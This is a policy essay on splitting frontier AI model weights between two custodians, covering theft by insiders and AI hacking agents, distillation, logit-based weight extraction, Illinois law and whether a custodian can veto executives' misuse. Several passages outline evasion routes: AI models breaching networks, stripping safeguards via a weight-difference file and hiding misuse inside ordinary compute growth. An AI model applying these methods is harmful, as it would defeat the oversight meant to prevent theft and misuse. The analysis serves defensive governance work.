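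In October 2026, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. OpenAI staff found the device on 30 September in a USB port behind a television, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI concluded that the recorder had been there since about 28 September and that its contents were encrypted. The engineer, a Saudi citizen, had worked at the company since July 2025 and was not authorized to attend meetings in that room. He has pleaded not guilty.

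OpenAI said it had no indication that the engineer had improperly accessed or removed weights, source code or customer data (Forlini, 2026, *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting secret recording device*). A specialist team had found the recorder during a sweep. But the FBI alleges that the engineer got back into the room on 5 October and looked behind the television, and that at about the same time he left a bag containing a similar device in another room. Forlini calls this a continued breakdown in security. By then, OpenAI was working with the FBI on when to dismiss him, to avoid disrupting the investigation.

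If the allegations are true, a second custodian would have made no difference, because the recorder could have picked up research results and plans, not weights. The case also makes it harder to treat insiders and states as separate threats. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports that, according to prosecutors, the engineer was in contact with the Saudi royal family, and a Saudi military official bought the tickets that the engineer's wife and infant son used to leave the United States. A state that can recruit someone at one custodian can try to recruit someone at the other. Both recruits would need access to their custodian's share of the weights, and both would have to stay undetected until they had copied matching shares.

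### An outside intruder

In October 2026, the security start-up Cathedral used AI agents to get into some of Anthropic's business systems, under a programme that invites outsiders to look for security flaws. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents exploited other companies' software that Anthropic uses for sales, personnel and IT. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models. Anthropic says they did not reach weights, source code or customers' conversations.

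The two companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the national security implications and did not disclose all of its testing, while Cathedral says it minimized its access to data. Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it and that it cut off access the same day, according to Tangermann's *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (2026).

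The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software, without success. This is mild evidence that a well-defended part of a company can resist attack even when the business systems around it are breached, although nobody has said how close those attempts came to the weights.

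According to the same report, several companies use the flawed software. If both custodians used it, the same flaw could let an intruder into both. That wouldn't be enough to steal the weights, but salary records and private messages could help the intruder find employees worth bribing or impersonating. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft and told the Washington Post that outside applications connected to a company's systems are a widespread problem. He thought Anthropic could have handled it better.

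Both custodians could keep their parts of the weights on machines with no connection to such software. A good single holder would do the same, so this precaution isn't an advantage of splitting the model.

### When a break-in costs $50

Attackers used to need more skilled people or more time to take on a second target. On 1 December 2026, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. The network's builders had not planted a way in, and its controls were stronger than those of the network that Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to defeat in April.

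In Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, the quickest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. That cost is a twentieth of the budget RAND allows its weakest attacker, so an attacker's budget is no longer a good guide to the defences needed.

The test was easier than a real theft in some ways. Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching the network, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off. Customers of the public service would face those safeguards, but someone running a downloaded model could remove them. The July estimate that Hedlin cites put downloadable models four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. If that gap holds, attackers could have a model of this strength without safeguards in the first half of 2027. Constantin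 (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

A second target of the same kind would double the bill to $100. It need not take any longer, because two copies of the model can attack at the same time. The effect on the chance of success depends on how strong the defences already are:

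| Chance of breaking into one custodian | Chance of breaking into both, if independent |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% |
| 50% | 25% |
| 78% | 61% |
| 95% | 90% |

The 78 percent row is a cautious estimate from the test, because a model with a true success rate of 78 percent would still succeed in all 12 attempts about 5 percent of the time. Requiring a second break-in makes theft 20 times less likely when each custodian is hard to break into, but makes little difference when both are easy. Break-ins at two real custodians might be less independent than the table assumes, since a model that finds a flaw in one can look for the same flaw in the other.

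The second custodian also gives another chance to notice the theft, which the test could not measure because the network had no defenders. Suppose each custodian detects half of all intrusions before the thief finishes copying. A thief would then go unnoticed half the time with one custodian, but only a quarter of the time with two. To benefit, the custodians have to warn each other at once and refresh their shares. Even then, any matching pieces the thief has already taken from both would give him some of the weights.

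### State services and isolated hardware

A foreign intelligence service can spend years looking for a supplier or contractor that the custodians share, and it can intercept equipment on its way to them. Against such an attacker, the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues relies on isolating the machines that hold the weights.

Split custody works well with isolation as long as the model stays in storage, because each custodian can keep its share in a vault with no network connection. A developer could use this for a model it has decided not to release, or for a backup.

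Isolation is harder to maintain when running the model. If two custodians each held some of the layers, even the small LLaMA-3.1-8B would pass 8 KB per token between them. Limiting their connection to one megabyte per second would therefore allow about 120 tokens per second, shared among all customers. The custodians would have to raise the limit, and a thief who controlled equipment at either end could hide stolen data in the extra traffic.

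Dividing the model can also reduce the warning time a limit provides. A thief inside both custodians can copy from them at the same time. With additive shares, this still takes 23 days, but with layer splitting each half is only 1 TB, so it takes 12 days. Each custodian would have to halve its limit to restore the original warning time.

### Routes that need no share

**Distillation**, or training one model to imitate another's answers, requires only an account with the service. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges, with over 13 million from MiniMax, over 3.4 million from Moonshot and over 150,000 from DeepSeek.

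All 16 million answers would cost only $240,000 if each were 1,000 tokens long and a million tokens cost $15. A rival also needs a capable model of its own to start from and the computing power to train it. The result is a different model with some of the original's skills, mainly in the areas the rival asked about, whereas the stolen file would provide all of them immediately. Split custody doesn't block distillation, because the two custodians together produce answers for anyone who appears to be an ordinary customer. It could make distillation harder to detect if the custodians run the model so that neither can read the requests.

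**Extraction through the interface** recovers very few of a model's weights. The last layer of a language model turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every possible token. A model might produce 100,000 scores from 2,048 internal numbers, so the scores can't vary independently. Someone who collects enough scores can work out how many internal numbers there are and recover the last layer's weights, except for an unknown mixing of those numbers. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues did this to two small OpenAI models for under $20, and estimated that doing it to GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000.

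OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response. Even without those changes, the thief would get only the last layer, not a working model. In a trillion-weight model that represents each token with 16,384 numbers and has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that layer would have about 1.6 billion weights, or 0.16 percent of the total.

**Training methods** can be worth more than the weights file to a company or state with plenty of chips. The file gives a thief one model, which will soon be out of date, whereas a better method makes every later training run cheaper, though the thief still has to pay for those runs and wait for them to finish. This kind of theft was a concern well before the OpenAI arrest. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets for a Chinese firm (Fortune, 2024). A second custodian could only increase this risk, because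 its engineers would have to learn enough about the model to help run it.

A would-be thief can download a complete, working open-weight model instead of stealing a closed one. Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that in early December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. A criminal who spent 23 days copying a newly released closed model would use up about a quarter of that lead before he could run it.

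The three-month gap understates what some thieves could gain because it compares publicly available models. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December came from tests of unreleased models. A state that stole an unreleased model could have its abilities before anyone else outside the developer. Divided custody is therefore most valuable against theft before and just after release, when complete copies are also most likely to exist.

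### What Illinois requires

Governor J.B. Pritzker of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, unlike the similar laws in California and New York, requires large developers to undergo annual independent audits. The law firm's summary also lists public disclosure of safety practices, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

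The Act applies to businesses that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and are developing a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before the governor signed it. A model below the compute threshold falls outside the definition, however capable it is. The state's attorney general and emergency management agency enforce the rules, and private citizens can't sue under them.

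Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* describes the duty as protecting weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access. The developer must set out its protections in a public safety framework that covers "unreleased model weights". According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the framework requirement starts on 1 January 2028, a year after the Act takes effect. "Unreleased" presumably means weights that the developer hasn't published, including those of a model it sells through an interface.

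None of these summaries mentions requiring developers to divide the weights or meet a particular security level. Split custody could therefore be one of the protections a developer lists, but it wouldn't be enough on its own to satisfy the law. The framework must also explain how the developer assesses catastrophic risks, approves deployments, uses outside evaluators and responds to incidents. An auditor who took the weights requirement seriously would ask about checkpoints and backups as well as the two shares.

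The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* may not apply directly to the second custodian. The pre-signing version defines an affiliate as someone who controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it. A properly independent custodian would be none of these, and it might not develop large models itself. The developer would then have to use its contract to give the auditor access to the custodian's half of the arrangement.

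Reporting rules leave another gap. According to McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight*, a theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury, although harm from a catastrophic risk can also count. A thief could steal one share, or even both, without causing death or injury. The custodians need to know about a stolen share while they can still refresh the other one, so their contract would have to require much earlier notice.

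A stricter law could test the custodians' defences directly. In Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, RAND researchers used seven US security regimes, including those for nuclear plants, chemical plants and health care, to design three possible regimes for AI:

- Congress could impose standards on all high-risk developers, with inspections, government break-in tests and the power to suspend operations.
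- The federal government could require security standards of developers that want to sell to it.
- The industry could certify its own members.

A fourth option relies on self-regulation and voluntary cooperation with the government. Mitch and colleagues rate the first option highest for security and likely compliance, but expect it to burden companies the most. They also consider it the only option that would defend against nation-states. Illinois has adopted the legal mandate and the audits, but government break-in tests do not appear in the summaries. Such tests would be the most useful part for split custody because they could show whether one method of attack works against both custodians.

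## Unilateral deployment: whether the second custodian can refuse

A developer's leaders can misuse a model with split weights by sending requests through the usual channel, and the second custodian's servers will help process them unless the custodian objects. To object, it needs enough information to recognise the misuse, a legal right to refuse, and a reason to use that right even when refusing is expensive.

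### What the custodian can see

If the custodians compute on shares, custodian B handles only random-looking numbers. It can't read the requests or the answers, so it could unknowingly help plan a cyber attack. But in Ma and colleagues' system, the operator of either server can see the number and dimensions of the calculations, so B should be able to infer how many requests are arriving and roughly how long they are.

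Ma and colleagues concede that private computation "may complicate monitoring and abuse prevention". They suggest checking users' identities, limiting how many requests each user can send, and auditing the answers when the system reveals them. That would normally happen on the developer's own server, so the developer would be auditing itself. B would have to insist that someone else control that server.

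Layer splitting protects the weights less well but lets B see more of how the model is used. The custodian holding the last layers produces each new token, so it can read the answer. The custodian holding the first layers can read the request, and it also sees the answer because each new token is fed back into those layers. Either custodian could run an ordinary misuse filter on what it sees.

With an enclave, what B can see depends on the software that both custodians approve. According to Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute*, the institute's demonstration with an untrusted borrower also aimed to give the model's owner reliable readings of computing volume and an off-switch the borrower couldn't remove. B could also demand software that filters or records the requests.

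Custodians who compute on shares could also run a small filter on shares and reveal only its result to B. But Davidson and colleagues warn that some misuse is hard to recognise in a single session. For example, political scheming can look like ordinary lobbying, and finding a software flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it.

### Microsoft's refusal in 2025

Microsoft once cut off part of a customer's service without looking at the customer's data. On 6 August 2025, the Guardian reported that a unit of the Israeli military was using Microsoft's cloud to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance in Gaza and the West Bank. According to *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), Microsoft then reviewed its own accounts, internal documents and messages. These records supported parts of the article and included information about the defence ministry's use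 of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance, and on 25 September it announced that it had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions.

A provider can therefore refuse based on business records alone. But Microsoft already had such records, and it acted only after journalists told it what to look for. Smith, the company's vice chair, acknowledged that some of the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft "could not access" because of its privacy commitments.

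The refusal may not have achieved much. The Guardian extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* reports that the unit appears to have moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the article, and that intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. According to Manila Bulletin's *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025), Microsoft would not explain how it would stop the military from using its hundreds of other subscriptions, and an Israeli security official said the decision did no operational damage.

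A custodian of a model whose weights are split would have more power, because no other company holds its share. If it refused a customer, that customer would have to find a different model.

### What the custodian could approve

| Unit of approval | What B would check | How an improper use could get through |
|---|---|---|
| Each request | The text, or a filter's verdict on it | The user splits the task into harmless-looking pieces |
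| Each customer | Who is asking, and for what business | The user is a front company or the developer's own staff |
| Each new version | Tests of the model's behaviour | Someone puts an approved version to a new use |
| Each large block of computing time | The amount used, against a stated purpose | The developer lies about the purpose |

Requests are too numerous for people to approve one by one. If a service received a million a day and a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each, B would need over 1,000 reviewers working eight-hour days.

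Auditing a random sample would take less work. Both custodians could store their shares of every request from the developer's own staff and of every answer, and an auditor could use them to reconstruct one exchange in a thousand. If the developer withheld its shares, B would stop the service. A secret project that made 10,000 requests would almost certainly have at least one in the sample. The chance would be 39 percent for a project that made 500 requests and 0.1 percent for a single request. Davidson and colleagues similarly note that reviewing logs afterwards helps mainly when the wrongdoer needs many answers.

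**Customers** are easier to approve, but only if the service can tell them apart. According to Lawfare, the US directive against foreign users led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone in June 2026 because the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality. A second government letter, on 26 June, exempted "certain trusted partners", according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). B could keep a similar list of approved customers, but it would not stop the developer's executives, because their company would be on it.

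B can intervene when there is a new version, since it has to receive a new share each time. A White House executive order created a comparable checkpoint in June 2026, a voluntary government review of advanced models that lasts up to 30 days before release (HSF Kramer, *License to model*, 2026). But Kwon and Casper point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that companies can adjust their internal systems continuously, without the separate releases that customers expect. Staff can also give a model new instructions or connect it to new tools without changing its weights.

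With additive shares, the developer might change the weights without B's help, because any change to its own share changes the rebuilt weight by the same amount. Suppose the developer destroyed its complete copies but kept a file of the differences between the model with and without its safety training. It could remove the safeguards by adding those differences to its share. The tags that detect altered numbers would expose this, but many of the faster systems don't use tags.

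**Blocks of computing time** are the easiest to measure. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) explains that a cloud provider's billing data can show whether a customer used enough hardware for long enough to run a particular workload. The provider can also compare the data with the customer's stated use. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal for providers to total each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings as the customer approaches a limit, without reading any data or code. A cloud provider's count is incomplete if the customer also uses other providers, but B's count would cover every use of the divided model.

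The count would still be weak evidence of purpose. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* treats as an open question whether providers can tell from the data they collect that someone is using a model for a cyber attack. The most workable arrangement is probably to approve customers and versions individually, give each internal project a computing budget, and sample its requests.

### Liability for a wrongful refusal

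Unless the contract lets B refuse, B breaches it by stopping the model and may owe the developer for the resulting losses. Suppose the model earns $10 million a day and B's fee is $20 million a year. If B stops the model for ten days and a court later decides that it was wrong to, B could owe $100 million, or five years of fees. If B instead approves a deployment it should have refused, it might owe nothing, because the people harmed aren't parties to the contract.

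Let p be the probability, in B's judgement, that a request is improper. If B cares only about money, it will refuse when

p × (cost of a wrongful approval) > (1 − p) × (cost of a wrongful refusal).

If a wrongful refusal costs $100 million and a wrongful approval costs $10 million, B has to be more than 91 percent sure that the request is improper to justify refusing it. A rise in computing volume will never make B that sure. If both mistakes cost $100 million, B only has to think that misuse is more likely than not.

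The contract could protect B from liability for refusing in good faith, for up to 72 hours, while an arbitrator considers the case. A partial model is the US law that protects banks from lawsuits for reporting suspicious transactions. Permanent immunity would go too far, because B could then stop the model to extract money or help a competitor.

The contract should also let B ask what a block of computing is for, and refuse if it gets no satisfactory answer. B then wouldn't have to prove misuse, which it could rarely do from the outside. None of these rights would help against a valid government order to run the model.

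### Fees and routine approval

If the developer pays B and can replace it, B risks losing its next contract whenever it refuses. Paying B through a regulator, for a term the developer can't cut short, would reduce that pressure. The fee should be fixed, because B would lose money by refusing if its fee depended on how much the model runs.

Even a well-paid custodian may start approving everything out of habit. If one application in 10,000 is improper and the staff handle 100 a day, they will see an improper one about every 100 working days, and it will probably look like the others. A regulator could keep them alert by sending false applications that they should reject, much as airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans. The results would also give the regulator some evidence of whether B ever refuses.

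### A secret project by the developer's executives

Executives can more easily hide their use of a model if nobody outside the company has access to it. Citing more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes that a company may use a model only internally for the model's whole life. Kwon and Casper point out that outsiders learn about released models from users, researchers and journalists, but have no such sources for internal ones.

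Suppose three executives at developer A want to use an unreleased model to break into the computers of a regulator investigating them. A and the second custodian, B, each hold an additive share of the model's weights, and B sees only how much computing is done.

The executives need a version without safeguards. Frontier companies often use such "helpful-only" versions in research, according to Kwon and Casper, so B may already have approved one for safety testing. The executives use an internal account that B has also approved. B then sees a 5 percent rise in computing volume.

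A rise of that size would not stand out. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026 the company's median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000. The researchers' use of coding agents was recently doubling about every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. If A's use of the divided model grew that fast, a 5 percent rise would equal about two days of ordinary growth.

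The executives could also keep total computing use steady by cutting back other work. In August, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments, and the computing power researchers devoted to Astra-class training fell by 59 percent in a week. OpenAI reports that other models took up about 85 percent of the difference, so the total barely changed. A custodian that saw only the total would hardly have noticed the switch.

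Suppose B does notice the rise and asks about it. A replies that its researchers are running more agents, which is plausible and may be partly true. B has no evidence of misuse and would face a large bill if it refused wrongly, so it will almost certainly approve.

The outcome could change if B had the right to sample internal requests, because a long hacking project would probably appear in the sample. An employee of A might also find out and warn B, as the Guardian's sources in effect warned Microsoft, so B needs a confidential way to receive tips. Davidson and colleagues suggest configuring AI systems to alert outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. Before approving a version, B could require it to send similar alerts about other serious crimes, but a version without safeguards might not send them.

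Once B knows about the project, it can use its share to stop the work within the hour, and the executives can't find another custodian with the same share. They could still switch to a model that A has not split, as OpenAI's researchers did in August when they moved to other models.

### What a veto costs

Delay reduces the value of a new model. A 30-day review of each version would use up about a third of a three-month lead over open-weight rivals. Requiring both custodians also increases downtime. If each is available 99.9 percent of the time and their outages are independent, the model will be down for about 17.5 hours a year, twice as long as with one custodian.

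A and B deadlock when A considers a use proper and B doesn't, since neither can outvote the other. An arbitrator can settle the dispute, but the contract has to specify whether the model keeps running in the meantime. If it does, the executives may finish their project before the ruling. If it stops, customers lose the service even when B is wrong.

Economists call it **hold-up** when one side demands better terms once the other can't easily leave. B could wait until A's customers depend on the model and then ask for more money. If a stoppage would cost A $10 million a day, A would have good reason to pay $50 million to avoid a week of it. A couldn't replace B without B's share. The contract should therefore fix the price in advance and require B to transfer its share to a successor when an arbitrator orders it.

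**Refusing in an emergency** could do more harm than the misuse B is trying to prevent. Anthropic's June shutdown took effect within hours, according to Lawfare, even for any users who relied on the models for urgent work. Custodians could approve some emergency uses in advance, such as defending a hospital's network, and review them afterwards. But the executives would then be tempted to call their own project an emergency.

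**Permanent loss** can happen without any dispute. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) split the decryption key for its 2025 election among three trustees and needed all three parts to count the votes. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier) explains that this was meant to prevent any two trustees from colluding. One trustee irretrievably lost his part, so nobody could ever read the result. IACR (2025) lists a second vote from 21 November to 20 December, ending more than a month after the first. Repeating an election costs far less than retraining a frontier model.

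### Two-of-two or two-of-three

heise online's *Key gone* reports that after losing the key, the IACR decided to require only two of the three parts in future, which slightly weakened its security. The table compares the same choice of how many shares to require for a model. In the last two rows, the developer holds one share and outside custodians hold the rest.

| Event | Chance for each custodian | Two-of-two | Two-of-three |
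|---|---|---|---|
| A thief gets enough shares to rebuild the model | 5% | 0.25% | 0.73% |
| The custodians lose the model permanently | 1% | 2% | 0.03% |
| Outsiders let an improper use through | 30% | 30% | 51% |
| Outsiders block a proper use | 5% | 5% | 0.25% |

Two-of-three custody makes permanent loss far less likely, but it nearly triples the risk of theft. It also makes unilateral deployment easier, because executives refused by one outside custodian can ask the other.

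These figures hold only if the custodians fail or make mistakes independently. With the shared flaw from the earlier example, the risk of theft rises to 1.16 percent for two-of-two and 1.47 percent for two-of-three, so the difference between them matters less. If a tenth of each custodian's 1 percent risk of loss comes from faulty backup software that all three use, the risk of permanent loss under two-of-three rises from 0.03 to about 0.12 percent.

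Each custodian in a two-of-two arrangement could instead back up its own share. If each copy had an independent 1 percent chance of loss, the chance of losing the model would be 0.02 percent, and executives would have no second outsider to ask. But each backup would give thieves another target, and backups wouldn't help if B refused to hand over its share. Two-of-three seems better for a model that hospitals or other essential services depend on. For a powerful model that only its developer uses, two-of-two with backups seems better, because an outage would do less harm and misuse by executives is a greater concern.

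### Cheaper ways to restrain leaders

A critic could agree that leaders need restraint but argue that split custody is a burdensome way to provide it. Published rules, outside audits and shared access don't require dividing the weights.

Published rules could forbid uses such as breaking into a regulator's computers, and the developer could train the model to refuse them. Davidson and colleagues recommend both. Rules also make it harder for leaders to tell their staff that an improper project is normal. But company policies are easy to change, and executives can avoid the refusals if they have a version of the model without safeguards.

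Outside audits could provide the information that B lacks. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) say developers should report which internal uses they prohibit, how many employees have access and how senior they are, and what share of internal computing goes to internally deployed models. Sensitive details would go only to regulators or trusted outsiders. They also describe how a staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several vulnerabilities that the company had missed.

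California's SB 53 requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. But according to Kwon and Casper, the state doesn't receive the underlying test data and has no independent way to verify the summaries. A quarterly report could also arrive long after executives had finished a unilateral deployment.

Giving auditors, legislators and many employees access to the same model would end the executives' exclusive advantage and let others use the model to look for signs of misuse. Davidson and colleagues favour wide access to AI for planning and strategy, but would initially limit strong hacking abilities to people who secure critical systems. The executives' project depends on those abilities, so shared access would help less here than an audit.

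Powerful leaders could remove many of these protections, but Davidson and colleagues expect even imperfect ones to help, because some leaders will misuse AI only if it is easy. So the critic is right about where to start. An auditor who could read internal requests would have a good chance of recognising the hacking project, whereas B, seeing only computing volume, would have almost none. But the auditor could only report it, and the executives could lock the auditor out or keep going until a board, regulator or court stopped them.

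The second custodian, B, would be most useful as a backstop for that auditor. B's approval could expire every week unless the auditor confirmed that it still had full access, so locking the auditor out would stop the model. If the custodians split only a decryption key and ran the model in an enclave, this would add little to the cost of the audit, but it would work only while the hardware was secure. Computing on shares of the weights would avoid that dependence, but it is still far too slow for a frontier model, so the critic's argument about cost is much stronger there.
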